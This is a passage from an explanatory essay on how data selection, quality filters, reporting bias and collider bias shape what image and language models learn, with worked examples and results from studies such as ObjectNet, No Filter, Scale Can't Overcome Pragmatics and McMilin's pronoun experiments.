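Comparisons within ObjectNet avoid that problem because a single team collected all the pictures in the same way. Barbu and colleagues report accuracy gaps of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. They also report that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels when only the favourable conditions are kept. However, they ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each kind of object before averaging, which exaggerates the gaps. Each object has about 160 pictures, or about 40 per room. For a model that is right 29% of the time, chance could produce an average gap of as much as 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms, even if the room made no difference. The reported gap between rooms is therefore poor evidence that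 backgrounds matter. The gap between viewpoints is harder to attribute to chance, because there are only three viewpoints and each has more pictures.

Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was closing. It has since closed for the best models. For *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained image models at Meta on 5.4 billion captioned web images, then on 22 million captioned videos. Their largest model gets 88.2% on the 113 shared ObjectNet classes and 85.4% on ImageNet, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because ImageNet's covers all 1,000 classes. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, it gets 79.0%. The smallest model in the family, whose image encoder has about a twentieth as many parameters, gets 71.9% on the shared classes and 78.4% on ImageNet, so a gap remains at that size.

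More varied data is one plausible reason for the improvement. Bolya and colleagues selected the 5.4 billion images by caption text only, as Shirali and Hardt recommend, but did not compare this with selection by image. Training methods also matter. While developing the model on a fixed data set, they gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet by randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images. Altered in these ways, a web photograph of an upright chair can stand in for some of the photographs that nobody posted.

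The largest model still scores only 62.3% on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. A chair turned on its side still looks different from a chair in a poorer household in another country.

### Filters that remove people and dialects

Automatic filters now do most of the selection that annotators did for ImageNet. Some are very crude. The filter for C4, a widely used collection of English text from Common Crawl, excludes every page that contains a word from a fixed list of offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) used a statistical model to estimate each document's most likely dialect, then compared the collection with and without this filter. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

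After the word-list filter, 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in African American English. The removal rates imply a share of about 0.11% before filtering, so the word list made the dialect rarer, but most of the shortage came from earlier stages. These counts depend on a dialect model that may misclassify some documents, and they do not measure how well a model trained on C4 handles the dialect.

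Quality filters can favour certain authors. To build the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise text that resembled sources such as Wikipedia. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that this classifier more often rated text as high-quality when it came from larger schools and from schools in wealthier or urban areas. If the target population includes all student writing, such a filter narrows "good writing" to the style of some students.

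Hong and colleagues audited the kind of CLIP filter that LAION used on CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image–caption pairs. The standard filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. They inferred from the images and captions which groups of people each pair related to. The filter excluded pairs relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and it was more likely to keep pairs relating to Western countries. Some of the groups it excluded more often were already rare in the unfiltered data. Pairs from stock-photo sites and from American and British news sites passed at much higher rates than average.

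Developers chose this filter because models trained on the filtered data scored well on tests such as ImageNet. Those scores are a reasonable way to check whether captions describe their images, but choosing a filter by them can also favor pictures typical of ImageNet. Another filter, DFN, is tied to ImageNet more directly. *SigLIP 2* (2025) points out that the filtering network was itself trained on ImageNet and two other image collections on which researchers then compare the finished models. In the comparison by Bolya and colleagues, a DFN model scores 84.3% on ImageNet but 79.6% on the shared ObjectNet classes. This gap is consistent with a bias toward ImageNet's typical pictures, but it is weak evidence, since several models from other developers also do worse on ObjectNet.

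### English captions only

To measure how a filter affects a model, researchers have to change the filter and keep everything else the same. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did this for a very common filter, keeping only images with English captions. They trained three image models on each of three datasets: images with English captions, images with captions in all languages, and the second dataset with its captions machine-translated into English. Every model had the same design and was trained on 10 billion examples from a large web collection.

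| Accuracy | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Guessing the country of a photograph after 25 examples per country (GeoDE) | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |

The English-only models did better on ImageNet and worse on landmarks. One of them labeled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. On Dollar Street, accuracy for the English-only models ranged from 29.9% for the poorest group of households to 62.4% for the richest. Training on all the images with translated captions narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

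Translation accounts for part of these gains. Without it, the models trained on all languages did no better on Dollar Street than the English-only models, within the margin of uncertainty. That could be because the test uses English category names, which suits models trained on English text. Guessing the country is a cleaner comparison because it uses only the part of the model that processes images. On that task, adding the other languages raised accuracy by about 13 points with or without translation, so the English-only models had learned less about how places differ.

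These results also limit the case for selecting by caption. A rule that keeps only English captions does not use the image, so it has the form that Shirali and Hardt recommend. It still narrows the range of images, because a caption's language is related to where the photograph was taken, and a kitchen in Lagos may look different from one in Leeds. LAIONet must share this limitation to some degree, because it includes only images with an English name in the caption.

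Pouget and colleagues found that the translated global data kept its advantages on landmarks and household objects after a quality filter trained on global data removed about 60% of the examples. They also tried correcting the narrowing afterwards, by training models on English captions first and then switching to global data. These models lost more ImageNet accuracy for each gain on landmarks than models trained in the opposite order. Models trained first on global data and then briefly on English captions matched the English-only models on ImageNet and did better on landmarks.

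### Do quality filters make language models worse?

In most experiments on text, however, filtering helps. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) continued training one existing language model on Romanian web text, either unfiltered or restricted to pages that a classifier rated as educational. The filtered text gave consistently better results. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose by 6% between the lowest and highest levels of a quality filter.

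A filter leaves less text, so a model may see the same pages repeatedly during training. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tested whether this repetition is harmful for German and found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one. The gains continued even after seven passes.

Filtering may help only when computing power is limited. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared several public filters with the unfiltered pool. A filter for English kept 28.2% of the text, and DCLM-Baseline, which combines deduplication with a quality classifier, kept 2.1%. Training on the whole pool gave better results than training on the filtered text only when the model was large enough and training ran long enough. A small model with limited compute has to train on the most useful pages, while a large one can apparently learn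 from the rest without much harm.

None of these comparisons directly tests whether filtering narrows concepts. They mostly report scores on standard benchmarks, which can rise while other abilities decline. The English-only filter, for example, raised the standard scores for images but made models worse at recognising landmarks. A filter that favours educational pages could raise scores on exam-style questions in the same way. The bilingual study describes a version of this problem. A translated collection of educational pages was expected to score highest, partly because the tests were translations too. To detect narrowing, researchers would have to test the models on the dialects, topics and authors that the filter removed.

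*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies whether text about AI affects how a language model behaves, and measures the behaviour that the filter was meant to change. It compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, with extra examples of well-behaved AI added to both. Filtering made a marginal difference at first, which largely disappeared after post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Later training was less successful at undoing the effects of the English-only filter on images. That may be because post-training targets a model's behaviour directly, while a short period of training on global data has to teach the model about landmarks and kitchens that it has hardly seen.

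## How what people leave unsaid distorts a concept

Reporting bias is the tendency of people to mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. Someone who posts a picture of a cat to the left of a dog, for example, will probably just write "a cat and a dog". A photograph can therefore pass every filter and still have a caption that omits most of what it shows. Reporting bias is a kind of selection, but it acts on statements about an item rather than on the item itself. If we treat each fact about an included item as a case, S equals 1 when someone stated the fact and 0 when nobody did.

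### Murders, spleens and plane crashes

Many early programs for collecting general knowledge used a claim's frequency in text as evidence that it was true or typical. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) questioned this in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times. Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text, found almost a million statements implying that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 implying that a person may have a spleen.

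For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the web text with official figures. The text mentioned plane crashes 603,933 times and motorcycle crashes 269,158 times, while 83 planes and 101,474 motorcycles crashed in the United States in 2006. That is roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash and 2.7 per motorcycle crash, a 2,700-fold difference. These rates are crude because the text also covers other years and countries, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

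Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for such gaps. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The other is that people like to talk about interesting things. Surprise alone does not predict what they mention. People describing a man they met may mention his brown hair, which is common, and leave out a scratch on his arm, which is less common but trivial. Newspapers and novels also differ in what they report, so no single formula converts how often something is mentioned into how often it occurs.

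### Counting green bananas

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that the phrase "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection. This can happen even if most bananas are yellow.

Suppose a collection of text mentions 1,000 bananas once each, and 950 of them are yellow and 50 green. Writers state the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 60% of the green ones, so the text describes 19 bananas as yellow and 30 as green. Green makes up 30 of the 49 colour mentions, or 61%, though only 5% of the bananas are green. Selective reporting has multiplied the odds of green by 0.6/0.02, or 30. A program that learns the colour of bananas from these mentions learns which colour writers state most often.

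If the two mention rates were known, dividing each count by its rate would recover the true numbers, 19/0.02 = 950 yellow bananas and 30/0.6 = 50 green ones. Inverse-probability weighting applies the same division to each included case. But the rates cannbe worked out from the counts alone, which are 19 yellow bananas, 30 green ones and 951 of unstated colour. The counts would be the same if there were 400 yellow bananas and 600 green ones, and writers stated the colour of 4.75% of the yellow and 5% of the green. Any number of green bananas from 30 to 981 fits them. In a collection ten times as large, green would still make up 61% of the colour mentions, just as Meng's polls kept their error when they reached more people.

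What sentences imply about the usual case may help where counting mentions does not. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have some. Similarly, a writer who mentions that a banana is green implies that most are not. A model that learned how people choose what to mention could in principle use these implications to correct for reporting bias.

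### Larger language models and the colour of things

Paik and colleagues tested whether what people leave unsaid about colour distorts what language models learn. They had crowd workers rate how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours. In Google Books, a colour word accompanied 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as cars. They then had models such as GPT-2 fill in the colour in sentences like "Most bananas are ...". The models' answers had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the colour counts in text, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings.

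Training on images as well as text helped models learn the colours of objects. Paik and colleagues trained a small network on 311 of the objects to predict colours from each model's internal representations, then tested it on others. Its predictions had a correlation with human ratings of 0.64 for CLIP and about 0.55 for the best text-only models. They concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

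This turned out to be too pessimistic for colour. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that Google Books mentions most often gives the right answer 43.9% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest version of GPT-3 was right 19.7% of the time and the largest 82.3%. Google's largest PaLM model reached 80.8%. As the PaLM models grew, their answers agreed more with people and slightly less with the text counts.

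Liu and colleagues could not determine how the larger models did it. The models may have picked up colours from longer passages that the counts of two- and three-word phrases miss, or they may have learned what "most" implies. Neither explanation requires training on images. An earlier study of smaller models, *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* by Shwartz and Choi (2020), found that their estimates were more accurate than raw counts for common but unspoken facts, but exaggerated very rare ones even more than the text did.

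### What captions leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that for some facts about images, scale does not help. They used Grice's maxims to predict which facts captions would omit:

- **Position.** "A cat left of a dog" contains more than most readers need, and it isn't clear whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's.
- **Number.** Counting six cats takes effort, and "a group of cats" usually serves as well.
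- **Absence.** Nobody has a reason to write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog.
- **Time.** Under a picture of a boy throwing a ball, the remark that it will later fall is too obvious to make.

To check these predictions, they searched for keywords in the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. They inspected 100 matches for each kind of fact to see how many described something visible in the picture. "Jeans under $25", for example, contains "under" but doesn't describe position.

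| | Keywords | Captions with a keyword | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | on top of, under, left of, right of | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Number | two to ten, 2 to 10 | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Absence | not, n't | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Time | before, after | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. It is also easier to learn than "before", because black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same colour, while images captioned "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

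These shares are rough. The list for absence omits "no" and "without", so a caption such as "a kitchen with no toaster" does not count. The researchers dropped "on" because most of its matches were phrases like "on sale", but this also excludes captions that use it for position, such as "a cat on a sofa". With only 100 inspected matches, sampling error alone could put the share for number anywhere from about 1.0% to 2.4%. A small share of LAION-2B can still be many captions, since 0.1% of two billion is two million.

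Even so, these captions do little to teach a model what "not" means, because almost everything they name is in the picture. A model that ignores "not" and matches pictures to the things named will be right about nearly every caption. It has learned a proxy concept that treats "mentioned" as "present", and it fails when someone searches for a kitchen with no toaster.

### Thirty-two sizes of the same gap

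Kamath and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions about each kind of fact. For absence, they paired each of 800 cropped photographs with four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not wooden". Three of the captions denied something true of the object. A model that ignored "not" would usually pick one of those three, so it should score below the 25% expected from guessing.

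The table compares five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, with two models that answer in text, Molmo 7B-D (open) and OpenAI's o1 (closed). People scored 100% on every test.

| Accuracy | Guessing | OpenCLIP, five sizes | Molmo 7B-D | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 25.0% | 26.0–30.6% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Number | 11.1% | 43.4–64.1% | 83.8% | 88.2% |
| Absence | 25.0% | 11.5–13.2% | 41.3% | 64.7% |
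| Time | 50.0% | 52.0–59.0% | 80.5% | 97.0% |

The OpenCLIP scores for absence show that the models relied on the proxy. They chose the right caption mostly when they had failed to recognise the attribute described as absent.

To measure the effect of scale, the researchers evaluated 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, in the amount of LAION data (80 million to 2 billion examples) and in the number of examples processed during training (3 to 34 billion, with repeats). The error on ImageNet fell steeply as computing power grew. The error on position and time did not fall, and the error on absence fell very slightly, staying at around 87%. Only counting clearly improved, but the trend implied that models would need several orders of magnitude more computing power to match people. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, since a larger crawl collects more captions from people with the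 same habits.

The extrapolation to human performance is the weakest part of this result. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such trends can break at much larger scales, as the trend for colour did in language models. The counting score is also hard to interpret because the test pictures came from LAION, although the researchers rewrote the captions.

Captions from other languages did not help either. The translated captions that Pouget and colleagues used also brought in new pictures, but such captions would help with these facts only if speakers of other languages stated what English speakers leave out. Kamath and colleagues tested one OpenCLIP model whose training data included translated captions. Compared with an English-only model of the same size, it did worse on position, counting and time, and 4 points better on absence, where it was still below chance. Kamath and colleagues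 conclude that speakers of all languages omit these facts. That is plausible, but a single pair of models can't establish it. The model with translated captions scored 20 points lower on counting, which suggests that the two models differed in more than caption language.

This account fits the models that write answers less well. Their scores often rise with the share of relevant text in their training data, but not always. About 6.0% of the training text for the open model LLaVA-1.5 involves counting, compared with 1.7% of LAION captions, yet LLaVA-1.5 scored lower on counting than the three largest OpenCLIP models. Molmo's training text has less language about position than LLaVA's (2.2% against 4.7%), yet Molmo scored much higher on position. Its developers had also trained it on the coordinates of objects, which a keyword search does not detect. The closed models did best on several tests,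 but their training data is secret, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether better captions, more data or a different training method explains this.

### When the caption does say "not"

A shortage of captions with negation may not be the only reason that CLIP ignores it. If a caption reads "a dog on a beach, not on a lead", the words "dog" and "beach" are usually enough to pick out its picture from the others in a training batch, so CLIP gains little in training from using the rest. Kamath and colleagues make this point themselves. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) goes further, arguing that the failure comes mainly from how these models compare images with text, not only from a shortage of data.

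*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) improves how CLIP handles negation without changing CLIP itself. A small text model finds the negated part of a caption. For "a kitchen with no toaster", CLIP scores how well the picture matches "a kitchen" and, separately, how strongly it suggests a toaster. Evidence of a toaster then lowers the overall score. On a test with four options, this raised the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B from 24.8% to 82.4%. Since the model was unchanged, it had evidently already learned to recognise the objects that the captions negated.

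However, the ability to handle "no" came from elsewhere. The text model learned to find negations from artificial sentences, and the researchers wrote the rule that reverses the score. Their result is therefore compatible with reporting bias as a cause of the failure, but it also shows that the failure can be fixed without new captions.

### Asking people to say it

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether people would include the missing facts in captions if asked. They had crowd workers caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of fact.

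| Captions out of 100 that state | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Absence | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The photographs stayed the same, and chance is very unlikely to explain a rise from 2 to 52, so the instructions almost certainly caused it. The result also shows that these facts are not too hard to put into a caption. The COCO baseline is a little unfair, because its instructions told workers not to describe the past or future. But the instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (part of Molmo's training data) produced no more statements about time than COCO's did.

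Requiring longer captions only partly fixed these omissions. When workers following the COCO instructions had to write at least 50 words, 10 of 50 captions described position and 25 gave a number, about double the earlier rates, but none mentioned absence or time.

Asking a language model for facts that people leave unsaid can also introduce errors. LLaVA-1.5's developers had GPT-4 write much of their training text and asked it to include counts and relative positions. Number words appeared in 12.4% of the text, but only about half of these cases matched the pictures when the researchers checked. Many descriptions were wrong, for example saying "left of" instead of "right of".

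Whether better captions lead to better models is less certain. The researchers lacked the resources to write enough of them to train a model from scratch, so they ran a smaller experiment on counting. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. The model then scored 54.4% on the counting test, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary LLaVA data, of which 6.9% involved counting.

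The difference is about 19 of the 507 test images, small enough that chance could explain it. The extra examples also came from an existing set of counting questions instead of newly written captions, so the model may have improved partly from practice at answering such questions. The researchers ran no comparable test for absence or time, where captions are most lacking.

### Position and negation in newer models

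Models now answer most simple questions about position correctly. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Space?* that most recent models they tested score over 90 on basic spatial relations in a single image, compared with 46.8 for the older BLIP-2. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 92.8% of questions about relative position but only 27.4% of questions about distance.

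Questions that depend on a point of view remain difficult for models. Deng and colleagues showed models two photographs of a scene and asked how the camera had moved between them. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.91 for people. *SATURN* (2026) tests whether models can combine spatial relations described from different viewpoints, and the three best models were right about 57.7% of the time. According to Kamath and colleagues, people avoid "left" and "right" in captions because the meaning of these words depends on the viewpoint.

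In the SATURN results, accuracy within the Qwen3-VL family was 24.3% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 26.4% for one with 235 billion. A model from the next generation, Qwen3.5, reached 57.8% with only 9 billion. That improvement came from something other than size, but the scores do not show whether it was the data.

Negation still causes errors in current models. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave models negated two-choice questions about images. Three open models with about 8 billion parameters each scored between 65.1% and 73.2% (guessing would give 50%). A sentence of advice on how to approach that type of question raised the lowest-scoring model to 79.1%, so that model already had some of the ability but did not use it reliably.

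In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". On questions about images, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their answer in only 57% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and the test. In the other cases, they repeated the answer that the negation had excluded.

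The two models did no better on questions without images, where they changed their answer in 32% to 67% of cases. Ordinary text is full of the word "not", so a shortage of negated captions cannot be the whole explanation. Yoon and colleagues found that in several open models, a negation weakens the original answer and strengthens an alternative, but this process fails when the model's confidence in the original is very high. Reporting bias could still contribute, because people seldom ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, but the experiment did not cover the models' training data.

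## How selection links things that are unrelated

Two things that are unrelated in the population can be strongly related in a data set if both affect which cases get into it. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell. Someone tosses both coins and rings the bell if either lands heads. Neither coin affects the other. But if the bell rings and the first coin shows tails, the second must show heads, whereas if the first shows heads, the second could show either.

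The bell is a collider, meaning a variable with two separate causes. The selection indicator S can also be a collider, and training a model on selected cases is like looking only at the tosses that rang the bell.

### When two causes of inclusion become linked

*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) gives an example from Wikipedia. If you guess the gender of a random person born in 1801, you will be right about half the time. If you learn that the person has a Wikipedia page, a man is the better guess, because few women of that period had access to the resources that lead to fame.

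Suppose 50,000 boys and 50,000 girls were born in 1801, and the same numbers in 1951. Of those born in 1801, 50 men and 5 women have a biography. Of those born in 1951, 100 men and 50 women have one. Women make up 9% of the people with biographies who were born in 1801 and 33% of those born in 1951. Among people with biographies, birth year predicts gender, although half the babies were girls in both years.

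The link appears because women's disadvantage changed over time. If women had one tenth of men's chance in both years, the 1951 group would have 100 biographies of men and 10 of women. Women would be 9% of the biographies for both years, so they would be badly underrepresented, but birth year would not predict gender. In general, for two yes-or-no properties,

odds ratio among included cases = odds ratio in the population × (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

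where p₁₀, for example, is the inclusion probability of cases with the first property and not the second. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. For the wolves and the snow, the factor is (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2), or 16. When the effects of the two properties simply multiply, it is 1. That would happen if birth year affected only whether someone wrote a biography, and gender affected only whether a filter kept it. A causal graph with arrows from both properties to S therefore allows a link but doesn't guarantee one.

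*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes a case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals tested severely ill people, while healthcare workers took frequent tests because of their jobs. Among people with test results, healthcare workers were much less likely to have severe COVID, so their occupation seemed to protect them.

Munafò and colleagues looked for the effect in a long-running study of mothers and children in south-west England. In the full cohort, they found no association between a genetic score for smoking and whether the mother had a degree (odds ratio 1.01). In a sub-study of families with DNA samples from several dates, the odds ratio was 1.20. Smokers were less likely to be in the sub-study and graduates more likely, which would produce a link in this direction. But the sub-study analysis covered only 791 mothers, and its 95% confidence interval (1.02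 to 1.41) overlaps the one for the full cohort (0.95 to 1.08). The genetic score itself did not predict who was in the sub-study, which also weakens the case that selection produced the link.

In their simulations of larger samples, about 500,000 people took part out of a population of nine million, and selection created a false association between a genetic score and an outcome. Even in the strongest setting, the association was only 0.008 standard deviations, yet the 95% confidence interval excluded the true value of zero in all 100 simulated studies. As with Meng's polls, the large sample made a small bias look like a firm result.

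### Confounding, and selection without a collider

Confounding also links things that do not affect each other, but through a common cause, as rain links umbrellas and floods. Comparing only rainy days removes that link, whereas restricting the data to one value of a collider creates one. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) argues that several biases with different names in epidemiology share this collider structure.

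Someone with data on the whole population can avoid collider bias by leaving the collider out of the analysis. *Selection Bias Requires Selection* (Lu, Gonsalves and Westreich, 2024) distinguishes adjusting for a collider from restricting the data to one value of it. Web data is already restricted to the selected cases, so leaving S out of the analysis does not recover the excluded ones.

Hernán (2017), in *Selection Bias Without Colliders*, points out that selection can also bias a result without a collider. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a disease in young people, from 20% to 10%, but leaves old people's risk at 20%. Half the participants in a trial are old. In the full trial, the risk is 15% with the drug and 20% without it, a ratio of 0.75. If all the old people drop out, the ratio among the rest is 0.5. The drug does not affect who drops out, so dropping out is not a common effect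 of the drug and anything else. The bias arises because the drug works differently in the group that left. If the drug had no effect on anyone, the ratio would be 1 with or without the old people. Hernán credits Sander Greenland with demonstrating this in 1977.

### A model with five equations

The simulation that McMilin used to connect collider selection to underspecified tasks has five equations. Each ε is a separate random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

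W = 5ε₁

G = 10ε₂

S = 1 if W + G + ε₃ > 20, otherwise 0

X = W + γG + ε₄

Y = γX + G + ε₅

W and G are the two unrelated quantities, X is the input, and Y is the label. When γ is 0, the input contains only W and noise, and the label depends on G. When γ is 1, G also affects the input, and the input affects the label.

McMilin says that selection keeps about 5% of cases, although the equations give 3.7%. A case with W at 0 needs a G of about 20 to get in, which is two standard deviations above average, while a case with W at 10 needs only about 10. The selected cases with low W therefore tend to have high G. McMilin shows the results as plots, and the equations imply these values:

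| | All cases | Selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between W and G | 0 | -0.69 |
| Correlation between input and label, γ = 0 | 0 | -0.66 |
| Slope of label on input, γ = 0 | 0 | -0.80 |
| Correlation between input and label, γ = 1 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Slope of label on input, γ = 1 | 1.79 | 1.76 |

The slope is the change in the predicted label when the input rises by 1. When γ is 0, a model trained on the selected cases learns a slope of -0.80, although the correct slope is 0. The association runs from the input to W, through S to G, and then to the label. When γ is 1, the model learns almost exactly the correct slope.

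The second result depends partly on how McMilin set up the selection. With γ at 1, the input and selection both depend on W + G plus noise, so once the input is known, learning that a case was selected adds little information. If selection depended on G and noise alone, with the same threshold, the slope would fall from 1.79 to about 1.3. An input that fully determines the label, like the sharp photographs of wolves, is safe under any selection rule, but one that only partly determines it may not be.

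### Pronouns, dates and countries

McMilin then looked for the same pattern in language models. The test sentences, such as "In 1953, ... was a teenager", gave no clue to gender, and the model had to supply the pronoun. She combined ten verb forms and six stages of life with either one of 30 dates from 1801 to 2001 or one of 20 countries, for 3,000 sentences in all. The countries were the bottom ten and top ten in the World Economic Forum's 2021 ranking of gender equality. She left out old age because many places have more elderly people of one gender.

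In these sentences, W is the date or country and G is the person's gender. McMilin assumes that both affect who gets written about, and that women's disadvantage is smaller in recent times and in more equal countries. If models have learned the resulting link between W and G, they should give "she" a higher probability for later dates and for countries higher in the ranking.

The first results came from BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that learned by filling in blanks in text. In McMilin (2022), *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, the correlation between the date's place in the sequence and the probability of a female pronoun was 0.83 for BERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa. For countries, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.72. But the probability of a male pronoun was only weakly correlated with the date (-0.12 and -0.29). McMilin suggests that some other selection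 effect made both models more likely to use pronouns of either gender after 2000.

The later study covered models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, which McMilin queried in February 2024, so all of them are now several generations old. The GPT models generally showed similar trends to BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa showed these trends without the instruction to fill in the pronoun that the GPT models needed, so the instructions alone can't explain them. The trends were weakest in BART and the UL2 models, which were trained on several kinds of task.

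Model size made relatively little difference, even though the largest models of known size had over 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Fine-tuning on example answers and training on human feedback appeared to matter more. These comparisons are rough because the models also differed in their data and design.

### Using the date to detect open questions

If the date affects a pronoun only when the sentence leaves the gender open, changing the date should show which sentences leave it open. McMilin tested this on 480 sentences about people in 60 occupations, adapted from a benchmark called Winogender. In "The doctor told the man that ... would be at risk without the vaccination", the missing pronoun refers to the man. Replacing "the man" with "someone" leaves the gender open. Each model completed every sentence twice, once with an early date at the start and once with a late one.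 If the probability of a gendered pronoun changed by more than half a percentage point, McMilin classed the sentence as open. For RoBERTa-large, the change was 0.1 points for the sentence with "the man" and 16.4 for the one with "someone".

McMilin also made a simpler set of 144 sentences that each mention only one person, such as "The female engineer said that ... would need more time". Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on open sentences and on settled ones, so guessing gives 50%.

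| Balanced accuracy | Original sentences | Simpler sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on example answers | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5, also trained on human feedback | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 70% | 86% |

McMilin reports a balanced accuracy of at least 84% on at least one set for four of these models (all but GPT-4), but only the first version of GPT-3.5 reached that level on both sets. With GPT-4, the method missed most of the open sentences because the date hardly affected the model's pronouns.

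RoBERTa-large's result on the simpler sentences doesn't fit the theory well, because the date changed the pronoun's probability even in sentences that stated the gender. The method wrongly classed 61% of these sentences as leaving the gender open, and it misclassified more than half of them for four other models. The threshold is very low, so many of the changes may have been small.

### What else could produce the pattern

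McMilin inferred the selection in these experiments from general knowledge of Wikipedia and Reddit, and could not inspect most of the models' training data. The trends fit this explanation, but they also fit others.

The most direct test of the mechanism compared BERT with RoBERTa, whose training data, unlike BERT's, included pages that Reddit users had linked to. McMilin replaced the dates with the names of Reddit forums, ordered by their share of female commenters. As she had predicted, the correlation with female pronouns was higher for RoBERTa (0.34) than for BERT (0.05). But the two models also differ in other ways, and the theory is about who writes comments on Reddit, not who writes the linked pages. McMilin calls for more robust tests.

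The trends may come from how people wrote as well as whom they wrote about. Older English texts often use "he" for a person of unknown gender, and a biography of a woman may spend many sentences on her husband. A model trained on equal numbers of men's and women's biographies for every birth year should show no trend if selection is the whole explanation, but some of the trend should remain if writing habits also matter.

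McMilin's prompts might also be measuring which pronoun is likely in a text. A sentence like "In 1801, ... was a teenager" is most likely to come from a biography or a history book, where "he" is the better guess. A model could then predict the text well and still be wrong about the population. If this explanation is right, the trend should shrink when the prompt says that the person was drawn at random from everyone alive that year. Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) found in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that the way they prompted models about occupations affected the gender balance of the answers more than the choice of model did. So the answer to any one prompt may not show what a model has learned about the population.

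A third possibility is that the date or country name shifts the pronoun just by appearing nearby. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". When the place or activity was stereotypically associated with women, the models identified the person as female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral sentence. Averaged over all the stereotypes, being near the place or activity had 73% as much effect as engaging with it, for example by shopping at the store. The study did not test dates or countries. If the same tendency explains McMilin's trends, a date should have much the same effect when it belongs to something else in the sentence, such as the year on a coin the person is holding.

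This possibility is compatible with selection, since selected text is one likely source of the associations. But if it is right, the models have not learned anything as specific as who gets a biography.

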